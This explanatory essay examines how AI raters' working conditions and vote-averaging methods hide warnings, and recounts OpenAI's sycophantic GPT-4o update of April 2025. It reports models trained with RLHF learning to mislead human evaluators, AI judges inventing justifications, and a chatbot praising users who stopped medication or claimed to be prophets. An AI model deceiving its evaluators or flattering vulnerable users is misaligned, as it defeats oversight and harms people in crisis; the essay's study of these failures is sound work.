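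Other researchers recorded how long workers chose to spend on a task. In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (2020), labels were significantly worse when workers spent less than 90 seconds on a task, but spending longer than that made no difference. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) found that the time workers spent labelling videos was only weakly correlated with recall, the share of correct labels that a worker found (0.227), and with precision, the share of a worker's labels that were correct (0.036). But workers who choose their own pace may be slow because they are careful or because they are confused, so neither study shows what happens when a manager halves the time.

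Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment closest to rating a chatbot, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 evaluators three minutes each to judge a model's answer to a question about a passage. The passages averaged 5,000 tokens (word fragments), very roughly 15 minutes of reading, so the evaluators could only search for the relevant parts. Ten students had ten minutes each to decide whether a program was correct. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

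The evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time about the passages and 31% of the time about the programs. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people tend to approve. The trained models were hardly more accurate, but the evaluators' error rates rose to between 48% and 59% for the passages and to 46% for the programs. Each question about a passage had only two possible answers, so the highest of these error rates was worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

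Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their results cannot show how many errors were due to haste. The model that produced the worst error rate had learned from the judgments of people who had no time limit, which suggests that haste was not the only cause. Giving raters more time would probably help, but a model trained on their approval might still learn to make its wrong answers more convincing.

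### Fewer raters and more automated rating

GlobalLogic's rating team began in May 2023 with 25 "super raters", most with advanced degrees, and by that summer the company was hiring up to 20 people a week. In the first months of 2025 it laid off hundreds. According to Fraizer, the headcount fell from 1,800 in January to about 1,400 by May. When managers told one team to expect more work, a super rater named Michael Bailey said it would be nice to have his laid-off colleagues back to help. GlobalLogic later fired him after he shared with other union members a recording of a disciplinary meeting.

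Job insecurity makes a time limit harder to resist. A contract worker for GlobalLogic told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the estimated time was "the almighty driver", particularly because of the layoffs. People could see that some targets were unrealistic, but they did not know how their colleagues were doing and feared falling behind.

Raters have been helping to automate their own work. One told the survey's interviewers that some tasks were "literally about rating AI tasks". Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater, said managers wanted as many ratings as possible, so raters who did not know something were told to ask Gemini, Google's AI model, and move on within five minutes. If a rater uses Gemini to check an answer that Gemini wrote, the check will miss any mistake that the model makes consistently.

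Automated judges do not need a timer and can apply a new guideline to every answer at once, but they have other weaknesses. *CLEV* (2025) found that language models used as judges tended to mark wrong answers as true when the correct answer changed over time. In one case, a model dated the latest American football game between the Patriots and the Dolphins to January 2023. The correct date was 24 November 2024, but the judge approved the answer and made up a justification. Newer models that can search the web may avoid this error.

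Google pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark it had just released that tests whether a response is accurate "with respect to given inputs". This can catch a model that misreports a document, but not one that repeats a mistake in the document.

### Whether Google ignores its raters

Google told the Guardian that it aggregates ratings and that they "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". It had told Engadget much the same nine months earlier, adding that the aggregate helps it measure how well its systems are working. In 2023 it told Bloomberg that ratings do not directly affect what its models produce, and said in the same reply that raters use a sliding scale to give "more precise feedback to improve these models".

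Google thereby concedes that a rater who marks an answer as dangerous has not fixed anything. But it denies only that ratings affect the product "directly". The statement would still be true if Google used ratings to build a reward signal or to choose between two versions of a model, because those effects are indirect. It would be true whether the ratings decided a launch or hardly anyone read them.

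The statement also weakens the workers' claim that hurried ratings make the product dangerous. If Google uses ratings only for measurement, bad ratings will not damage the model, but they will cause Google to misjudge how well it performs. Collecting more ratings will not correct an error that most raters share. If raters notice only a quarter of the wrong answers, a model that is wrong 20% of the time will appear to be wrong 5% of the time, however many people rate it.

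Even if Google mainly compares one version with another, as it might reply, missed errors can distort the comparison. Raters will miss the same share of errors in both versions, whether a quarter or three-quarters, only if the errors are equally easy to notice. In one of the tests by Wen and colleagues, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model's training and 65% afterwards. At those rates, a model that was wrong 20% of the time both before and after training would seem to have cut its error rate from about 12% to 7%, ignoring any correct answers the evaluators rejected.

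Some workers reported problems in addition to scoring answers. One told the Guardian that they had reported a model for giving unequal answers on Palestinian and Israeli history and had received no response. The contractor may never have passed the report on, or nobody may have read it. Google may also have read it and decided that the answers were acceptable, or changed the model without telling anyone. Not all of these possibilities would involve overriding the worker's feedback.

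In 2023, raters told Alba that they could reach Google only through a comment box on each task, and that they did not know where the responses came from or where their feedback went. They could say that nobody answered them, but they had no way to find out whether anyone considered their comments.

It is also unclear how typical these workers are. The Guardian's ten interviewees were less than 1% of the 1,400 raters GlobalLogic employed that May. Content workers have less reason to speak to a reporter, although some with complaints may have stayed silent because of confidentiality agreements or fear of dismissal. AWU-CWA and TechEquity tested their survey on union members, then circulated it on social media and through worker networks, which would also tend to attract people with complaints. Stackhouse and Lauzon belonged to the same union, which has an interest in linking poor working conditions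 to dangerous products because the public may care more about unsafe chatbots than about how raters are treated.

Bloomberg saw documents showing the three-minute deadlines, and TechCrunch saw the rule on skipping, so the central facts about working conditions do not depend on the union's account. The effect on Google's models is much less certain. Google could measure it by having experts rate a sample of the same tasks without a time limit, comparing their scores with the timed ones, and counting how often a rater's comment led someone to change a model.

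## How averaging hides rare or minority warnings

A rater with plenty of time can spot a dangerous mistake, mark it correctly, and still have almost no effect on the model. Labs often turn raters' choices into a reward signal, and a warning can get lost in that conversion without anyone deciding to ignore it.

### From votes to scores

A common way to make the conversion is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

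P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a larger gap in A's favour moves the probability towards 100%. The lab looks for the scores that best fit the raters' choices.

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers about a medicine. Ninety prefer A because it is clear and friendly, while ten prefer B because they notice that A gives a dangerous dose. The scores fit these votes best when the formula gives A a 90% chance of being preferred, which requires A's score to be ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than B's. The gap would be the same if the ten had disliked A's formatting or clicked the wrong button. The model learns a strong preference for A, and the scores don't record that A's dose is dangerous.

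Training can then enlarge the majority's lead. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies the odds of giving A rather than B by e^β(r_A − r_B), where β is how hard the lab pushes for high scores. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it will give A 90% of the time when β is 1. When β is 2, it will give A about 99% of the time and the safe answer only about 1% of the time, even though a tenth of the raters objected to A.

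Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user stated a false belief. For each question, they compared the scores of 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

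The rule that the majority wins has one exception. When a lab averages over many pairs of answers, a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow victories. But a defeat is lopsided only if nearly all the raters who see that pair vote the same way, and a nurse who is horrified by an answer still has only one vote.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved more generally that when a lab pools ratings from people with different preferences, Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by *Borda count*, the average share of votes that an answer wins against the alternatives. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

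Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving out the grants helps 80% of students by 1 point each and hurts the other 20% by 10 points each. On average, students lose 1.2 points, but 80% of them vote for the answer without the grants. A lab that asked students how much each answer helped them, and averaged their replies, would keep the grants in.

So averaging can preserve more of a warning than counting votes does. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, found some evidence of this in an experiment with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Participants used a five-point scale to rate answers to prompts about gender. About three people rated each answer, and they disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven models to be less toxic, combining the ratings in five ways.

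| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Took the average | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating was hardly better than averaging, so this experiment does not show that averaging loses much. Majority voting did considerably worse. Unanimous ratings may have done poorly partly because the researchers had to discard most of the answers, leaving too little data. Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

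### What an overall score leaves out

A single quality score can also hide which faults raters saw. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Most of the texts came from language models of the time. A different group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, and the researchers calculated how much each kind lowered the overall rating.

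Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors had much less weight, and four kinds of error, including harmful content, had none.

The crowdworkers may still have minded harmful content. Each of those four errors occurred in less than 1% of the texts (fewer than nine), which was probably too few for the calculation to detect an effect. A lab that looked only at overall ratings would have the same problem. Even the separate error labels could lose a warning, because four people checked each text and the researchers recorded the most common answer. An error that only one checker noticed did not count.

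Raters also use the same scale differently. If a strict rater gives everything one point less than a lenient colleague, a model whose answers go to the strict rater will look worse than it is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, looked for such differences in data from OpenAI's research on summarising news. Fifteen trained raters had given 6,312 ratings, on seven-point scales, to summaries from 19 sources, mostly AI models. Their agreement was weak to moderate, between 0.31 and 0.50 on a measure where 1 is perfect, though the figures were low partly because the raters gave so many high scores.

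Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used a model from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model:

log(P_k / P_k−1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives a text a score of k rather than the score just below it. These odds rise with the quality of the text and fall with the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the rater. The threshold describes how readily that rater moves from one score to the next, so the model can account for raters who avoid the ends of the scale.

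A system called T5 had the highest raw average of the AI models. After the correction, two models trained on human feedback overtook it. One of those two had been scored by strict raters who kept to the middle of the scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call their results a proof of concept. Many summaries had only one rater, and the researchers had to analyse each system separately, which makes the comparison between systems less reliable.

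This correction could also remove a warning. A nurse who consistently scores medical answers low because she notices wrong doses looks like a harsh rater. If the lab adjusts for her apparent severity, it will raise the scores of answers she was right to mark down. Somebody has to check the answers to tell a perceptive rater from a harsh one.

### Adding user approval

A lab can change which answer wins by adding another reward signal, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data that OpenAI has used. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. On the main signal alone, the candid answer wins. If the lab gives the main signal a weight of 0.8 and approval a weight of 0.2, the totals are:

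- candid: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62
- flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

The flattering answer now scores higher, although the raters behind the main signal have not changed their ratings. In this example, any approval weight above one-seventh reverses the order. The person at the lab who chose the weight may never have seen either answer.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta researchers Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which answers users of Meta's chatbot would mark with a heart. They chose this signal partly because users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

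They tested all three versions on users, with at least a million prompts each. Hearts became 9.7% more common with the lower weight and 28% more common with the higher one. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, and it began ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" According to the paper's introduction, these gains came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the scores in its results fell for both.

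The heart model also tended to give low scores to proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down. Filtering the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers relied on the safety score to compensate. They measured this trade-off openly and recommended using hearts only together with other checks, but the heart signal was attractive partly because it predicted that customers would return.

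### Faults too rare for a trial

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 10,000 conversations. The chance that a test of 5,000 conversations contains no example is (1 − 1/10,000)^5,000, or about 61%. If users then have 100 million conversations with the model, it will give dangerous advice about 10,000 times. Testers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, and they would still have to recognise it.

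A bigger trial will not reveal the fault if the lab looks only at an average. Each version in Meta's trial gave a million answers, and such a fault would appear in about 100 of them. Meta's users put a heart on only about 0.1% of answers, so a million answers would receive about 1,000 hearts. A hundred ordinary answers would receive an average of 0.1 hearts, so the total would hardly change even if nobody gave a heart to any of the dangerous answers.

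Labs can sometimes estimate a rare risk before it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) calculated how likely each test question was to produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. They then extrapolated from the ten riskiest questions to a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time.

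A factor of ten is a wide margin, and about a third of the forecasts for the riskiest question were too low. The method also assumes that the test questions resemble those users will ask. Like other fixed tests, it covers only dangers that someone has thought of, such as instructions for making a poison gas.

### The case for averaging

Individual raters make many mistakes, and averaging is a good way to cancel them out. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of how creatively AI models draw, cites an earlier study in which 50 people rated the creativity of 11,075 drawings. Two people's ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39, but the average of about eight ratings had a reliability of 0.84, where 1 would mean no random error.

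A lab could avoid losing any warning by giving every rater a veto, but it would then reject many harmless answers. If each rater independently objects to 5% of harmless answers, at least one member of a panel of ten will object to about 40% of them. With a panel of 100, that rises to more than 99%. Requiring two objections from the panel of ten would reduce the false alarms to about 9%, but the lab would then ignore a warning from a nurse who was the only rater able to recognise a wrong dose.

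Not every disagreement is meaningful. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), which studied hate speech labels, acknowledges that when three people split two to one, the dissenter may have a different standard or may have misread the post. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that some ratings reflect no underlying preference, in which case preserving them would preserve noise.

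It can be hard to tell the difference even in a study designed to find meaningful disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians which of three answers were acceptable for each of 107 questions, with three people judging each question. On 79% of the questions, a majority accepted more than one answer, so training on a single winner would have discarded an answer that most raters accepted.

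However, the participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of the questions would have had more than one majority-approved answer, almost exactly the 79% that the study found. The participants' written reasons are therefore better evidence of real differences in outlook than that figure is. Also, a lab loses much less by discarding an acceptable answer than by discarding a warning about a dangerous one.

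### What more raters can fix

Adding raters reduces random error and makes it more likely that at least one will notice a problem. If one person in ten can spot a particular mistake, there is a 35% chance that nobody on a panel of ten will see it. With 30 raters, the chance falls to 4%.

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, describe Google Research simulations of how many raters a lab needs to compare models reliably. The simulations used 100 to 50,000 items and 1 to 500 raters per item, and were based on real ratings of material such as toxic comments. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often required more than ten. Adding items helped more than adding raters if a lab only wanted to know how often a model matched the majority's opinion, but capturing the range of opinion required more raters per item. About 1,000 ratings could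 be enough if the lab divided them well between items and raters.

That advice seems to conflict with *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), which found that, for a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Both can be right, because one rating per document may be enough to show which system is generally better but cannot show whether a second person would have objected.

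A follow-up to the Google work suggests that evaluations may need many more raters. Earlier simulations treated each rating as independent, although the same person usually rates many items and brings the same habits to all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this using 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. On seven of eight measures, they could tell a good model from a worse one, but only with 40 to 100 raters per conversation and 1,000 to 5,000 ratings in total. They made the worse model by altering 30% of its responses at random, a far larger difference than a fault in one of 10,000 conversations.

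Hiring more raters does not change how the lab combines their votes. If 10% of people object to an answer, the Bradley-Terry gap will stay near 2.2 whether the lab asks 100 people or 100,000, and the larger sample will only make the lab more certain of that figure. More raters also won't correct mistakes that raters share. Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of texts, checked a sample themselves, and found that crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive writing.

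To keep a minority's warning, a lab needs to do something other than average the ratings. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each answer and choosing cautiously, so that an answer with a wide range loses to a slightly less popular one that nobody thinks is terrible. They tested this on data from raters who had been told to judge either helpfulness or harmlessness. Choosing cautiously greatly reduced how often the reward model favoured harmful answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But a wide range shows only that people disagree, and the objectors may be wrong.

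Another option is to let one objection trigger an expert check without blocking the answer. With the false-alarm rate above, ten raters would flag about 400 of every 1,000 harmless answers. At ten minutes each, an expert could check them in 67 hours. For a million answers, the checks would take one person more than 30 years, so a lab would have to limit them to certain subjects, such as medicine, or to a sample of answers. Averaging would lose these warnings at any organization, but a company in a hurry has an extra reason not to pay for the checks or wait for the results.

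Changing the rule for combining ratings also won't help if the lab never collects the warning. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that minority views can disappear earlier, when a lab selects its raters and writes their instructions. If a contractor drops people who often disagree with their colleagues, it may dismiss the nurse before anyone decides how much her rating should count.

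## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The people at OpenAI deciding on the launch considered whether those doubts were reason enough to hold the update back, and decided they were not. OpenAI started withdrawing the update four days after the rollout began.

OpenAI published two accounts of what had gone wrong, a short one that week and a longer one on 2 May. In November, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries added employees' recollections. The three accounts agree on most events, but they differ on what the testers had noticed and leave different impressions of why the company went ahead.

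### How the update became sycophantic

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into a single model and evaluated the result. The April changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, involved user feedback, memory (the chatbot's ability to draw on earlier conversations) and fresher data.

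The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Even a small weight on approval can make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

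OpenAI called this an early assessment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes a different explanation that Aidan McLaughlin, one of OpenAI's model designers, gave on X: the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. A system message, or system prompt, is a set of instructions the model receives before the user's first message. But OpenAI still withdrew the model after changing the system prompt, so the prompt was probably not the whole problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined the update found that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges users liked.

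### From the tests to the rollback

The engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests of these with some users, and a version that staff called HH did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This trial was not an independent check on the training, because HH had learned partly from users' clicks and so would tend to do well when OpenAI counted clicks again. Choosing the most popular of several candidates also favoured the one that pleased users most, for good reasons or bad. The offline evaluations looked good too, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. The remaining check was the "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone.

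Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH was too inclined to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. The team had doubts about HH, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial.

The decision-makers could also have postponed the launch long enough to investigate. Georgetown Law lists two public sets of sycophancy tests, and Anthropic had developed its own in 2022. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model copies the user's manner, but had not made this research part of the release process. Existing tests might have missed the fault in HH, since much of the research concerns models that agree with false statements, and a model can gush without saying anything false. But the testers could still have compared a few hundred answers from the old and new versions without knowing which was which, which would probably have taken days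 rather than weeks.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Altman announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise from ChatGPT. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

Other answers were more worrying. Fortune reported that the chatbot enthusiastically encouraged a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". When another user said they had stopped medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, the chatbot said it was proud of them.

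By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it was trying to avoid new faults.

The A/B test may have measured users' preferences correctly despite the outcry. The people who complained may have been a vocal minority, so the average user could still have liked HH. Praise may also be pleasant at first and grating after two days. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

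The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Altman, the chief executive, had publicly criticised it, writing that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG therefore remained the default model for hundreds of millions of people a day.

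OpenAI could no longer say that the problem was vague or unnamed. But keeping GG was a trade-off, because users also benefit from better mathematics and coding. Wanting to keep those gains does not by itself show a commercial motive.

The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. Most of these crises may have involved GG or other versions rather than HH, which was the default for only a few days. Altman and other executives had been receiving strange emails since March, before HH was released, from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

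### What the testers flagged

OpenAI wrote in its 2 May post that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Citing three employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team did so before the launch because of HH, OpenAI's statement is hard to defend.

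The newspaper describes the channel before it describes the launch, but gives no date for it. The team may have set it up before the launch, since OpenAI acknowledges that it had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", or only after users complained.

The testers may have described the flattery without calling it sycophancy, because over-the-top language is a matter of tone and style. Both accounts would then be literally true, though OpenAI's would make the warning sound less specific than it was. Hindsight could have led the employees to make it sound more specific. By November, everyone knew what had been wrong with HH, and someone who had felt vaguely uneasy in April might remember having identified the problem clearly.

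Some retellings overstate the disagreement. The Decoder reported that the team had "warned against the release", which is a stronger claim than the one in the article it was summarising. A tester can find a model too flattering and still think it should launch, especially if it is better at other things. OpenAI's post shows that the decision-makers considered withholding HH, but not that the testers asked them to.

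The date of the Slack channel, messages about HH from before 24 April, and the testers' written reports would help settle the matter. A record of what the people who approved the launch had read would be particularly useful. If the testers wrote that HH was sycophantic and a manager summarised this as "slightly off", the decision-makers would have overridden a weaker finding than the one the testers had made.

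Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 for much of this information, including who authorised the release and what internal reports of sycophancy existed. Lawsuits could reveal some of it, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents. A California judge consolidated 13 suits against OpenAI in early 2026, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, a Wall Street Journal reprint. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026) reported that by June at least 18 suits were in a coordinated proceeding and Florida had become the first state to sue. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026) later described suits by eight states.

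However, many of the complaints focus on the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, so the plaintiffs may not ask for records of the April 2025 update. Companies also often settle before such records become public.

### Trust in users or pursuit of growth

OpenAI says it trusted its users, and a lab under no commercial pressure might have done the same. The quick rollback fits this explanation, because a company that cared only about how often users returned would have had a reason to keep HH. But OpenAI also had a selfish reason to withdraw the update, because the ridicule was damaging its reputation.

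The case for a commercial motive begins with OpenAI's decision to measure usage. Nick Turley, who joined the company in 2022 to help it develop products that made money, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. He said this was controversial because colleagues did not see why usage mattered. By April 2025, return rates had become important to his team, and he was overseeing the GPT-4o update.

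OpenAI defended this measure in August in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It argued that if ChatGPT helped people, they would want to subscribe long term.

OpenAI's interests and its users' interests probably often align, but a return rate does not distinguish between a person who comes back because ChatGPT fixed their spreadsheet and one who comes back because they have no one else to talk to. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use chatbots more, but it is a reason to doubt that more frequent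 use always means a more helpful product.

People who trained GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that they had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the ones users preferred. They also said OpenAI credited the model with large increases in daily users in 2024 and 2025, according to Mint.

Another Journal article, quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, reported that early versions trained heavily on these preferences hardly improved on tests of science and reasoning. Engineers kept relying on the method, which they called LUPO ("local user preference optimization"), because users liked the results. Some staff had already warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

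If this is right, OpenAI had heard about the general danger before its testers noticed anything odd about HH. The staff are anonymous, though, and the passage does not give the date of their warnings or OpenAI's reply. The poor results on science tests are also weak evidence of cynicism, because such tests don't measure whether an answer is clear or pleasant to read, and a company can reasonably want its answers to be both.

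Semafor's *ChatGPT’s latest model ‘noticeably more sycophantic’* (2025) quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that OpenAI was "optimizing for engagement". Current and former employees told reporters that many of the company's initiatives resembled the growth tactics of Meta, where a large group of its staff had worked before. According to The Decoder, this intense focus on user growth reportedly contributed to the departure of Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, who opposed it. These accounts describe the setting in which managers made decisions, but they are not evidence about the decision on HH in particular.

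Neither OpenAI nor Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a deadline or a rival's launch that would have made a week's delay harmful. There is stronger evidence of commercial pressure in OpenAI's earlier choice of what to measure. The company had spent two years building ways to measure how often users returned, but it had no deployment test for flattery, even though it had told its models not to flatter. When the testers objected, the managers may have sincerely believed the better numbers, but OpenAI had better numbers on return visits partly because it wanted growth.

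### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's main promise, to make behaviour problems launch-blocking, covered hallucination, deception, unreliability and faults of personality. The company said it would stop a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would:

- add sycophancy tests to its deployment process
- give more weight to spot checks and hands-on testing
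- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise would have allowed OpenAI to block HH but may not have required it to. OpenAI did not say how serious a tester's concern had to be to block a launch, or who would judge that. A manager could still accept that behaviour problems should block a launch and decide that "slightly off" was not enough of a problem. A stricter rule would have stopped the launch until someone had investigated the objection and written down why it was mistaken or unimportant.

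Outsiders also cannot easily check whether OpenAI has kept the promise, because they see the updates it launches but not the ones it blocks. Three months after the rollback, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. The company also had not disclosed the benchmarks it used to decide on releases.

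System cards can only partly fill this gap, because OpenAI said in May 2025 that it published them for "big new launches". It had considered the April update too subtle for a proper announcement, so OpenAI could release and withdraw an update like HH without publishing a card. For a bigger release, a sycophancy score in the card would show that OpenAI had run a test. To show that the test could block the launch, the card would also have to state a failing score that OpenAI had chosen before seeing the result.

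Stanford researcher Sanmi Koyejo doubted that any quick fix would be enough. He told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would require more substantial changes to how developers train models.

### Code orange and code red

GPT-5, the next big release, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. An MIT group that had worked with OpenAI on the earlier study also found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises, although it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

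Many users disliked the change and said GPT-5 was colder. OpenAI had tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time, but the backlash was so strong that the company quickly restored the old model for paying subscribers.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees who could read it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

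Code Orange is much more direct evidence of commercial pressure than anything known about April, because Turley himself gave the reason at the time to the people who had to act on it. However, no evaluator findings are reported to have conflicted with the new goal, so Code Orange shows a motive for overriding testers but not a case of it happening.

The people most at risk are too few to have much effect on a target for daily users. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This does not mean that ChatGPT caused them. If the chatbot became worse for that group and slightly more enjoyable for everyone else, the number of daily users could still rise.

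Altman went further in December and declared a "code red", the highest of the company's three levels of urgency. About two weeks earlier, Google had released a model that outperformed OpenAI's best on several benchmarks. *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that Altman wanted the chatbot to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. To free up staff, OpenAI delayed other projects, including advertising.

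Most of these are ordinary improvements, and the name "code red" may sound more dramatic than the event was. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before to focus its staff on a single goal.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that Altman told staff in the memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". These signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to assessments by professionals. OpenAI had partly blamed the same kind of feedback for HH's sycophancy in April.

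According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman now thought the company had dealt with the worst effects and wanted the benefits. A person who had worked on the model told them that the earlier shift to user signals had produced a "wow" bump in daily use. OpenAI might be able to use these signals safely if it had a good sycophancy test with the power to stop a launch. Otherwise, it would be taking a risk it already understood, and it could no longer explain a bad result by saying it had not known what to look for.

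OpenAI has since tried to bring back GPT-4o's warmth while giving users more control over it. Fortune (2026) reported that the company took account of people who preferred GPT-4o's conversational style when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can choose a tone such as "friendly" and adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. This helps people who find praise annoying, but someone who has become dependent on an agreeable chatbot may choose the friendliest setting, which is harmless only if ChatGPT still tells them when they are wrong.

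GPT-4o itself remained available to paying users until 13 February 2026. OpenAI said publicly that it was retiring the model because only 0.1% of users still used it each day. Mint reported that people briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had also found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. If so, OpenAI eventually acted on a safety concern even though this upset some of its most loyal customers, but by then relatively few people still used the model.

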